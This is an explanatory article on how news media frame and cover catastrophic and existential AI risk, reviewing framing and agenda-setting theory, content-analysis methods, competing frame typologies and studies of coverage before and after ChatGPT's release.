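# How the news media cover catastrophic risk from AI

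## What catastrophic AI risk is and how news about it is studied

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The harm could come from people using an AI system against others or from the system's own behaviour. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or its prospects collapse irreversibly. Most people hear about these possibilities from newspapers, broadcasters and the technology press, which have covered them far more since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers, mostly in communication studies, political science and computer science, have produced a small literature on the content and effects of that coverage.

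### What counts as catastrophic

The usual example of catastrophic misuse is a person with little training who uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon. In a loss of control, by contrast, a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and they can no longer stop or correct it. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that the danger lies in competence, not malice, because a very capable system will be good at reaching its goals whether or not they match ours. The public seems to distinguish between the two risks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans worry much more about people using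 AI to harm others.

Bias, fraud and job loss differ from catastrophe in scale, and usually in how far society can repair the damage. They are also already happening, so a reporter can find a victim, a court case or a redundancy notice. Reporters covering a catastrophe that has not occurred have to work from warnings, laboratory tests and forecasts.

Expert classifications divide AI risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by where the harm comes from: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has no separate category for catastrophic risks, so biological and chemical weapons come under malicious use, along with scams and blackmail, and loss of control comes under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability. Effects on jobs are a systemic risk. The 2026 edition does not cover bias, privacy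 or copyright, all of which the previous year's edition covered.

News articles mix these risks even more freely. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) extracted 36,793 negative impacts of AI from 12,385 articles, or about three per article. The mixing is partly because people who warn of catastrophe often list different kinds of risk together. Nerlich records that after the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, issued its statement on extinction in May 2023, BBC News summarised the centre's concerns as chemical weapons, misinformation, concentrated power and human dependence on machines. A passage in *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), a headline item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, ranges from a bioweapon attack and a nuclear bomb to the slow hoarding of the world's economic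 resources.

Critics of the warnings also discuss both kinds of harm in one article to argue about which deserves attention. Lennard's (2026) column for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, contrasts executives' talk of apocalypse with the harms of data centres and military AI. Such an article covers both catastrophic risk and present harms, so anyone counting articles by topic has to decide which category to put it in.

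### Framing and agenda-setting

Nearly all of this work uses an idea from communication research, the news frame, which is a pattern of selection and emphasis that shows the audience what kind of story an event is. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the source of the standard definition, gives frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. One sentence can serve several of these functions, and a frame need not serve all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgment and US support for the other side was the remedy.

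An example from AI news is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher, from the AI lab Anthropic in September 2026. (An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models.)

- The title of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) names a problem, puts the companies behind it and finds them at fault.
- Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a report for Fortune, makes the missing remedy the story: Coxon has not told people what to do.

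What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman writes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He also describes the best-known demonstration that wording alone can change people's choices, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The programme with a certain outcome was chosen by 72% when it was described as "200 people will be saved", but by 22% when it was described as "400 people will die".

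Few news stories differ only in how they present the same facts. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, complain that researchers measure frames inconsistently and often confuse a frame with a topic. A story about AI and unemployment and a story about AI and extinction have different subjects, so a reader who reacts differently to them may be reacting to the facts rather than the presentation.

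Some of the studies also use the word "frame" in an unrelated sense from linguistics, where a semantic frame represents a type of situation and its participants. The sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" contains a Warning frame, with artists as the speaker. Software can find thousands of these frames in a body of text, but counting Warning frames does not show whom an article blames or what it recommends.

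Agenda-setting concerns attention. It is the effect by which issues that get more coverage come to seem more important to the public or to politicians. Scheufele and Tewksbury put the difference from framing simply: agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, and framing affects how they think about it. An example:

- In early September 2026 the news media gave heavy coverage to Coxon's warning that AI could end humanity.
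- An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found growing concern.

That sequence is consistent with agenda-setting but does not prove it. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that opinion had already turned against data centres in February and March.

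Researchers usually test for the effect by ranking issues twice, once by how much coverage they received over several weeks and once by how many people then name them as the country's most important problem. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first such study in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* reports that most of these comparisons produce correlations of +.50 or higher. Results vary widely, though. The correlation was +.90 for a local newspaper in Pamplona in 1995 and +.39 for four newspapers in a Japanese mayoral election.

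The effect also has limits. Saturation coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal did not make Americans judge the president by it. McCombs explains such failures by a "need for orientation," meaning that people take their priorities from the news when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. For newspapers, the correlation was +.29 among people with a low need and +.68 among those with a high one. Almost everyone is unsure about AI catastrophe, so on this account the news's influence on people's priorities should depend largely on whether they think the subject is relevant to them.

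### How a content analysis works

Most of what researchers know about the coverage comes from content analysis, in which people or software systematically code a defined sample of news items. Researchers first choose which outlets to include. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) took a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. This left 18, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, but excluded the New York Times, the main source of data for several of the largest earlier studies. Open sites reach more people, but paywalled papers may have more influence on officials and experts, and a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

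Ryazanov and colleagues searched each site for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning" over a twelve-month period and retrieved 15,539 articles. They removed about 61% of these: 132 that were not in English, 4,827 complete or near duplicates, and 4,525 that did not mention AI in the body of the article. Of the 6,055 that remained, 5,846 mentioned AI and 209 mentioned only ChatGPT. Removing duplicates keeps one much-copied story from being counted as many separate decisions to cover AI, but it also ignores the additional readers that copies on other sites reach.

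The choice of keyword can change a count of articles several times over. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 318 pieces. That was more than four times the number they judged to be really about AI after reading them, which was 74. One of the rejected pieces was about linking military and civilian research and mentioned AI only as one field among several.

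The word "existential" causes different problems for searches. In June 2023, Nerlich searched the Nexis database for "existential risk" together with AI and found over 2,000 articles in all English-language news since 2005, and about 200 in UK newspapers. The phrase also covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, so some of the articles may be about those risks and only list AI among them. The word's meaning has also changed. Nerlich quotes a writer for The Independent who observed in 2022 that "existential" used to suggest personal angst and had come to refer to the fate of the planet. Searching for the word also misses articles that use terms like "doom", "wipeout" or "the end of humanity" instead.

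Allaham and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on the researcher's own vocabulary by drawing 31 search terms from frequent phrases in New York Times articles on AI and nine from articles in a database of AI failures. The 40 terms produced 921,057 links, of which 178,172 were to recognised news outlets. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

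After choosing a sample, researchers write a codebook, a set of rules for classifying the articles. Bruinsma and colleagues told their coders to summarise each piece in a sentence, give it a label, mark it as no risk, short-term risk or long-term risk, and explain the choice. A piece counted as dealing with risk only if risk was part of its core argument. Long-term risk included "hypothetical scenarios and/or existential threats", so even that category is broader than extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues used a much looser rule for one of their measures, counting any article with at least one danger-related semantic frame. Because the rules differ, the shares of coverage that each team counts as dealing with risk are not comparable.

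Coding needs a check, because a rule is unreliable if two careful people apply it differently. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people independently sort 400 sentences by whether AI appeared as a source of danger, as neutral or as a protection against danger. They agreed more than 75% of the time. In the later half of the sample, one coder found AI to be the danger in 64% of sentences and the other in 67.5%. That is close enough to trust the general picture, but not to read much into a difference of two or three points.

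Raw agreement overstates how consistently coders apply the categories, because some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Two people who guess evenly among three categories will agree a third of the time, so 75% agreement gives (0.75 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.62. When one category dominates, more matches happen by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa. Measuring agreement requires at least two people to code the same text. The Swedish team divided its articles among three coders, which spread the work but left less overlap to compare. One team member had co-written two of the opinion pieces, so the team gave those to someone else.

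Researchers now use software for much of the coding and check its output against human judgments. Allaham and colleagues sorted 300 impacts by hand into seven risk categories and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o sort the same ones. The model's average F1 score was 0.90 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's placements in a category that were correct with the share of the items belonging in that category that it found. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried a different model, Gemma, and found its risk coding unreliable, so a good score for one model and codebook does not carry over to another.

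Even if researchers code articles accurately, their categories may not separate catastrophic risks from other risks. In the seven categories that Allaham and colleagues used, articles about AI annihilating humankind fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with articles about chatbots with weak guardrails. Articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons fall under misuse, along with articles about disinformation. Readers therefore can't tell from the category totals how much of the coverage is about catastrophic risk.

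### What each kind of evidence can show

Content analysis describes texts but cannot establish how readers interpreted them. Entman argued in 1993 that readers bring their own ideas to an article, so they may overlook what it stresses or focus on something it mentions only in passing. He also objected to simply adding up positive and negative statements, as if a remark in the last paragraph mattered as much as a headline.

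Researchers often study changes in coverage by comparing fixed periods before and after an event, known as an event window. This comparison alone does not show that the event caused the changes. Ryazanov and colleagues, who compared the language used in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, state this limitation in their own study.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
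|---|---|---|
| Frame theory | Which parts of a story to look for | How common any frame is |
| Content analysis | What a defined set of articles contains | Effects on readers, or editors' motives |
| Time series and event windows | Whether coverage changed, and when | That the event caused the change |
| Case studies | How one story started and spread | Whether other stories spread the same way |
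| Financial records | Who paid whom, and how much | Whether the money changed the coverage |
| Experiments | Whether a given text shifts people's answers | Whether the shift lasts outside the experiment |
| Surveys | What people believe at a given date | Whether the news gave them the belief |
| Critics' audits | Particular faults in particular articles | How typical those faults are |

### Timeline

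- 2007: The first article in Nerlich's collection of British newspaper pieces on AI and existential risk appears.
- 2012: The University of Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk draws press attention, and some tabloids call it a centre for Terminator studies.
- May 2014: Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warn in The Independent against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.
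- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- Early May 2023: News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and is warning of existential risk.
- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of executives and academics sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
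- September 2026: Coxon's resignation post passes 100 million views, On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) takes up the argument, and Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, finds the coverage short on answers.

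## The frames researchers find in AI news

Researchers have published at least half a dozen lists of the frames in AI news, and no two match. Much of the difference comes from their methods. Some researchers read a few newspapers closely, others searched large archives for phrases chosen in advance, and one team used software to group words with similar meanings.

### Narratives and dramas

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives about generative AI. Their list is the one closest to the debate about catastrophic risk. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI* (2024) briefly defines each narrative.

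- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
- **Effective accelerationism:** developing AI quickly will help solve global problems, and the risks are minimal.
- **Immediate societal risks:** the real dangers are current ones, such as deepfakes.
- **Balanced risks:** long-term and present dangers both deserve attention.

These are positions in a public argument more than ways of telling a news story. *The Stories We Govern By*, an analysis of manifesto-style texts, identifies nearly the same camps: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress present harms. A journalist can quote two of these camps against each other without adopting either view. An article's tone does not reveal its narrative either. The Hertie School, where one of Gilardi's co-authors works, reports that 46% of the generative-AI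 articles in the study were negative, but an article about deepfakes can be as negative as one about extinction.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises what she sees as panic about AI, put ten frames on a single scale, which she describes as running from the most pro-AI to the most anti-AI. The list appears in *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023), which she wrote for readers who felt swamped by news of chatbots. The scale suits arguments about whether AI is good or bad, but it suits other stories less well. For example, an article about a race between the United States and China may be enthusiastic about AI and alarmed about who gets it first, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

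João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they concluded that "hype" was too simple a description of the coverage. They propose "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology, and journalists both narrate the story and take part in it.

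All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. States built nuclear weapons and have limited them by treaty, whereas climate change has many contributors and builds up gradually. A coder who recorded only "comparison with another catastrophe" would miss this difference in who is responsible and what they might do.

Magalhães and Smit also found a recurring assumption, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability," that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain. This leaves out the possible remedy of not building or deploying the technology. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The finding that the assumption recurs in three countries does not depend on this judgment about what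 newspapers ought to do.

### Lists built from searches and software

Searching for set phrases lets researchers cover far more articles. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from a Georgetown University research centre, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, published from 2012 to 2020. It looked for four frames: Competition, Killer Robots, Economic Gold Rush and World Without Work. To count as Competition, an article had to mention AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "battle". Of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 (2.6%) contained at least one of the four frames. Most of the others had no frame the researchers could identify, and many were plain financial reports.

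The search terms determine what such a count means. The list for Killer Robots, a frame about autonomous weapons, included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so an article about a civilian AI system escaping human control could count as a story about weapons. A search also does not distinguish between views a journalist shares and views the journalist only reports. One of the team's examples of the Competition frame is a CBS News story describing tensions between the United States and China as "stoking the narrative" of an AI arms race, which could be a criticism of that narrative.

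Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, identified frames by searching for words drawn from the articles. The sample was 240 British articles from 2023 with "generative AI" or a similar phrase in the headline or lead. Graves-Sandriman read 20 of them for themes, drew up word lists, searched the full sample and checked each match in context, removing those where the article's writer had negated or questioned the word. The resulting frames included Human-Like, Revolutionary, Easy to Use and Beneficial Yet Risky.

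In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) relied more heavily on software. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, 84 words on average. Their software gave every word a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so that words with similar uses lay close together. It then found a smaller set of points, called discourse atoms, from which it could approximately reconstruct the positions of all the words. The researchers labelled each atom based on the words nearest to it.

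The researchers call the results "atomic frames", but many are simply subjects, such as Cancer, Vacuums and GPUs (the chips used to train AI). They acknowledge this and describe the atoms as building blocks that people combine. For example, an entrepreneur might combine GPUs with the idea of a fourth industrial revolution, while a critic might combine them with fear. Some labels may also mislead. The words nearest to the atom labelled "X-risk Campaigns" include "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", so it may have more to do with such weapons than with extinction.

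The paper's main framework draws on these atoms and on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023. It consists of three debates, each of which bears on a different part of a news frame:

- **Method** is about whether people design an AI system's abilities or the abilities emerge as the system grows. This affects what a story gives as the cause of a danger.
- **Mind** is about whether AI is a tool or something closer to a coworker, which affects whether a story blames the user, the maker or the machine.
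- **Morality** is about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, so it concerns the remedy.

One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team argues that this kind of interpretive work shouldn't require agreement between coders. The debates are useful for reading the news, but nobody knows how consistently other people would apply them.

### Five working frames

For stories about catastrophic risk, these lists reduce to five working frames. The reduction is a convenience, not the finding of any one team.

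| Frame | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Implied remedy | Textual signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Society may miss large benefits | Slow adoption, or the limits of older tools | Companies as providers, cautious institutions as obstacles | Invest, adopt, remove barriers | "Revolutionary", "breakthrough", "supercharged"; a company as the only source |
| Doom | Mass death or permanent loss of control | Powerful systems that people cannot control, or misuse of them | Developers, governments, or nobody | Pause, ban, treaty, strict regulation | "Extinction", "wipe out", "take over"; nuclear comparisons |
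| Corporate drama | A struggle over power, money or principle | Ambition, rivalry, broken promises | Named executives, boards and investors | Resignation, lawsuit, new leadership | "Ousted"; private messages; unnamed insiders; attention to motive |
| Science | An unanswered question about what AI can do | Missing evidence or a poorly understood mechanism | Researchers and testers | More testing, replication | Methods, sample sizes, outside experts, stated uncertainty |
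| Competition | A rival may get ahead | The rival's progress, or weakness at home | The rival, or one's own government | Spend more, restrict exports, loosen rules | "Race", "battle", "Sputnik", "supremacy" |

Doom corresponds to Gilardi's existential risk narrative. Hype combines accelerationism with the Economic Gold Rush and Revolutionary frames, and Competition comes directly from Imbrie and colleagues. Corporate drama is narrower than the drama Magalhães and Smit describe, because it centers on the people who run, finance or leave AI companies. Science has the least support in the AI studies, although an earlier typology of science-policy debates, which Graves-Sandriman reviews, includes a frame about uncertainty. The table has no category for immediate harms such as biased hiring software, so a coder working on general AI news would need to add at least one.

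Hype is a special case because it means overstatement. A coder can find promotional language in an article, but needs outside evidence to show that a claim is exaggerated, and that evidence may take years to emerge. Vicsek and colleagues (2026) study hype in elite American newspapers together with disappointment, which follows when expectations fail.

Hype and doom can be hard to separate because both present AI as extremely powerful. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the message "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may lose its second half as it spreads, and that the remaining half excites investors. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, played a critical role in the decision to start the company. Researchers classifying articles can usually best distinguish the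 two frames by whether the implied remedy is investment, which indicates hype, or restraint, which indicates doom.

The doom frame can also overlap with the competition frame. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that campaigners replaced talk of extinction with talk of "national security" while keeping many of the same policies. Weiss-Blatt opposes these campaigners, and this account of their motives is disputable. Still, such a change in wording would look like a decline in doom coverage to anyone who counted only the word "extinction".

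References to science fiction are another unreliable sign, because a journalist can mention the Terminator films either to frighten readers or to mock the people giving the warning. Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics examines how British news about existential risk draws on science-fiction stories.

### Coding the extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 makes a good test because it is only 22 words long. It names a problem, extinction from AI, and asks the world to make reducing that risk a priority. It does not explain how AI might cause extinction, blame anyone or propose a law, so journalists had to supply those parts of the frame or leave them out. Three outlets opened their reports as follows:

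- **BBC News** used the headline "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". The first sentence said that the experts included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- **The New York Times** used "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The first sentence described AI as technology the leaders "were building" and said they wanted it considered a risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars.
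- **The Guardian** used "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts". The first sentence repeated the call to prioritise AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear wars.

Suppose two coders, A and B, read only the headline and first sentence of each of the three reports. Both identify the problem as extinction in all three. Both also record the cause as "AI technology", since none of the openings describes a mechanism. But they disagree about who is responsible and what remedy the text suggests.

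| Report | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | Extinction | AI technology | None given | None given |
| The New York Times | Extinction | AI technology | A: the industry; B: none given | A: treat AI like pandemics and nuclear war; B: none given |
| The Guardian | Extinction | AI technology | None given | A: make it a global priority; B: none given |

Coder A thinks the words "were building" in The New York Times assign responsibility to the industry, while Coder B thinks they only explain who the speakers are. A also counts a call to give the risk priority as a remedy, but B requires a specific action, such as a pause or a licence. Both positions are reasonable, and researchers would have to choose between them when writing a codebook.

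The coders agree on nine of the twelve entries, or 75%, but both would label all three reports "doom" overall. A study that recorded only that label would show perfect agreement and omit the coders' disagreement over whether the press held AI companies responsible.

Coders may disagree further if they use more than the opening. The BBC report later included researchers who thought the fears were overblown, so a coder who read to the end might choose Gilardi's balanced risks narrative. A coder who believes executives issue such warnings to advertise their products might choose hype. Nothing in the three openings supports that reading, and a codebook can exclude it by telling coders to use only the text.

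Software that looks for semantic frames would produce a different result again, finding a Warning frame in the first two headlines, which use the word "warn", but not in The Guardian's, which uses "say". Ryazanov and colleagues found that AI was part of the situation in almost 82% of the Warning frames in their sample, as it is in these two headlines. Text searches also miss visual design, such as Time magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word.

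### When a topic is called a frame

The main weakness of this research is that it confuses frames with topics, a problem Scheufele and Tewksbury complained of. "AI and healthcare" is a topic. The frame of a story on it could be hype if the story promises a cure, science if it examines a clinical trial, or corporate drama if it follows a fight over a hospital contract. Knowing that 10% of articles are about healthcare does not tell us how many use each frame.

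Graves-Sandriman makes this criticism of two studies, one by Dennis Nguyen and one by Nguyen and Hekman. The first yields four themes: politics, research, big technology companies and their products, and the "automated-datafied society". *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a later study of English and Spanish news, combines topic modelling with an analysis of language, but its six narratives still mix topics with frames. "AI versus human" describes a conflict, but "surveillance" is a topic that a story could favour or oppose.

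Graves-Sandriman uses four tests from the communication scholars Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson to separate frames from themes. A frame must have identifiable features in the language, occur commonly in journalism, be easy to distinguish from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. These tests do not fully separate the two. Graves-Sandriman counts a theme as common if its words appear in more than 10% of articles. Words about existential threat appear in 12.1% of the generative-AI articles, but Graves-Sandriman treats existential threat as one concern within Beneficial Yet Risky. Another researcher could apply the same threshold and report an existential-threat frame.

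Researchers also sometimes put the same words in quite different categories. Imbrie and colleagues used "fourth industrial revolution" as a search term for World Without Work, a frame about AI replacing human labour. Graves-Sandriman treats the phrase as a sign of the favourable Revolutionary frame in news about big data. Anthis and colleagues list it among the "dynamics" of AI systems. "Superintelligence" is a common word in warnings about extinction, but a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues, which Graves-Sandriman reviews, uses it as the name of a positive frame.

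Percentages from these studies can look contradictory when they measure different things. Imbrie and colleagues found any of their four frames in only 2.6% of articles, whereas Graves-Sandriman found words for the Revolutionary frame alone in 63.8%. Imbrie and colleagues looked for fairly specific phrases in every article that mentioned AI, while Graves-Sandriman counted words as common as "transform" in articles with generative AI in the headline or lead. To compare the two periods, a researcher would have to apply one codebook to both sets of articles and record each article's topic separately from its frame.

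## How coverage changed after ChatGPT: studies that count articles and words

Two research teams have compared AI news from the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with news from the six months after. Both found that there was several times as much coverage after the release, and that more of it was negative.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

AI was a niche subject in the news until the mid-2010s. After that, studies worldwide recorded a large rise in attention, and the tone was mostly optimistic, according to *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage* from CAIS (a German internet research institute, not the Center for AI Safety). Brantner and Saurwein, whose work Ryazanov and colleagues review, studied coverage from 1991 to 2018 and found that about 40% of all mentions of AI were in articles from 2018.

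Saba Rebecca Brause and three co-authors reviewed 30 studies of AI in the media and found that coverage was mostly positive and treated AI mainly as an economic subject. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) connect the business angle with journalists' reliance on industry sources. Citing Brause and co-authors, they also note that the research is limited by its focus on Western outlets, especially American and British ones.

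Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the claim that the press is biased against AI. They used software to score the tone of New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018, and of a broader set of outlets over three months in 2017 and 2018. They found no negative bias in either. Ryazanov and colleagues object that such software doesn't show how it calculates a score, which makes the result hard to check in detail.

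Coverage can also be favourable overall while worry about particular dangers grows. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found consistently more optimism than pessimism. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reports that they also found growing concern about loss of control, ethics and jobs, and rising hopes for healthcare and education.

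Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found that coverage slowly became more critical. They analysed 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The number of articles peaked in 2018 and then fell. Software scored each article by how close its words were in meaning to a list of positive and negative words, and the scores became more negative over the period. On average, the two newspapers' scores were slightly negative and the two technology sites' scores were slightly positive.

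This doesn't contradict Garvey and Maskal, because an average over 62 years can hide a change in the last ten. It is also little evidence of how the media cover catastrophe. After a preliminary reading of 180 articles, Nguyen and Hekman chose four risks to search for: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. An article about a system escaping human control would not have counted unless it also mentioned something like privacy or hacking.

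### The year before the boom

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives the closest view of coverage just before ChatGPT. It covers 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, that dealt with AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it emphasised the benefits or the costs of AI.

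Benefits led in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead came entirely from The Wall Street Journal, which supplied almost half of the sample:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

Without The Wall Street Journal, costs would have led by 46% to 34%. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were much more favourable.

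The most common complaint was about AI's technical shortcomings, which over half of the articles mentioned. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, usually meaning a system that can do most human tasks as well as people can) hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as hype. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present.

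Vicsek and colleagues also counted the three newspapers' AI articles from 2010 to 2024. The number peaked in 2019, dipped, and then surged in 2023. Because ChatGPT was released during the dip, the increase after it looks larger than it would if measured from 2019.

### How Ryazanov and colleagues measured danger

Ryazanov and colleagues made the fullest before-and-after comparison, using 5,846 articles published on 18 popular free news sites between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. They kept only the 49,120 sentences that mention AI and ran them through LOME, a program that labels semantic frames. LOME was trained on FrameNet, a database that links English words to the situations they describe.

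Take the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", which appeared earlier as an example of a Warning frame. The coding has three steps:

1. The program identifies "warning" as a word that signals the Warning frame.
2. It looks for the participants that FrameNet lists for a warning. It labels "artists" as the Speaker and "against using AI-generated images?" as the Topic.
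3. The researchers check the frame against their list of 19 danger-related frames. Warning is on the list, so the article counts as one with a danger frame.

The danger in this example is presumably to artists' work. The list also includes frames for theft, arrest, deception, weapons and military matters, so it covers far more than catastrophe.

The program found 420,155 frames across the sample, or between eight and nine per sentence. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% after it. Danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

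The second measure, danger frames as a share of all frames, is more reliable. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, and an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to contain a danger frame. Some of the rise from 37.7% to 44.8% in the share of articles with a danger frame would therefore have happened even if the language had stayed the same. The share of all frames does not depend on length in this way, and it still rose by about a quarter.

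Two frames account for about four-fifths of that rise, as articles reported more warnings and referred to risk more often. Warning became three times as common relative to other frames, and Risky_situation, signaled by words like "risk" and "harm", became nearly twice as common. The shares of the frames for catastrophe, killing and weapons showed no statistically significant change. The phrase "experts warn" adds to the Warning count even if the article then disputes the experts.

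### More articles or more danger?

The growth in coverage mattered more than the change in language. The 18 sites published an average of 132 AI articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. Multiplying these by the shares with a danger frame gives:

- **Before:** 132 × 0.377, or about 50 danger-framed articles a month.
- **After:** 842 × 0.448, or about 377 a month.
- **After, if the share had not changed:** 842 × 0.377, or about 317 a month.

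Growth in AI coverage alone would have produced about 268 of the 327 extra articles a month, and the higher share of AI articles linking AI with danger added the other 60 or so. A reader of general news would have come across more than seven times as many of these articles, though the change would have seemed modest to someone who read only AI news.

Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold rise in media attention in their abstract, but a more than sixfold rise in the number of articles in their results. The monthly averages support the lower figure, since 842 ÷ 132 is about 6.4.

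The mix of outlets changed as well. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those from MSN, which republishes other outlets' news, came from before the launch. Coverage on the five Indian sites grew about tenfold, while BuzzFeed's only tripled. If the sites that published mostly after the launch also used more alarming language, the overall share of danger language would have risen without any site changing how it wrote. Google Search, which the team used to find the articles, may also favour recent pages, though the team doubted this had much effect.

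The later period also includes the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, which came out a day before the period ended. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from that of the warnings.

### What the danger was

To find out what the danger frames were about, two coders read 200 randomly chosen danger-related sentences from each period. One had a background in computer science and the other in social science. The table gives each coder's counts out of 200.

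| What the sentence was about | Before: coder 1 | Before: coder 2 | After: coder 1 | After: coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI as a source of danger (total)** | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
| Unspecified or broad dangers | 26 | 32 | 56 | 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Jobs | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
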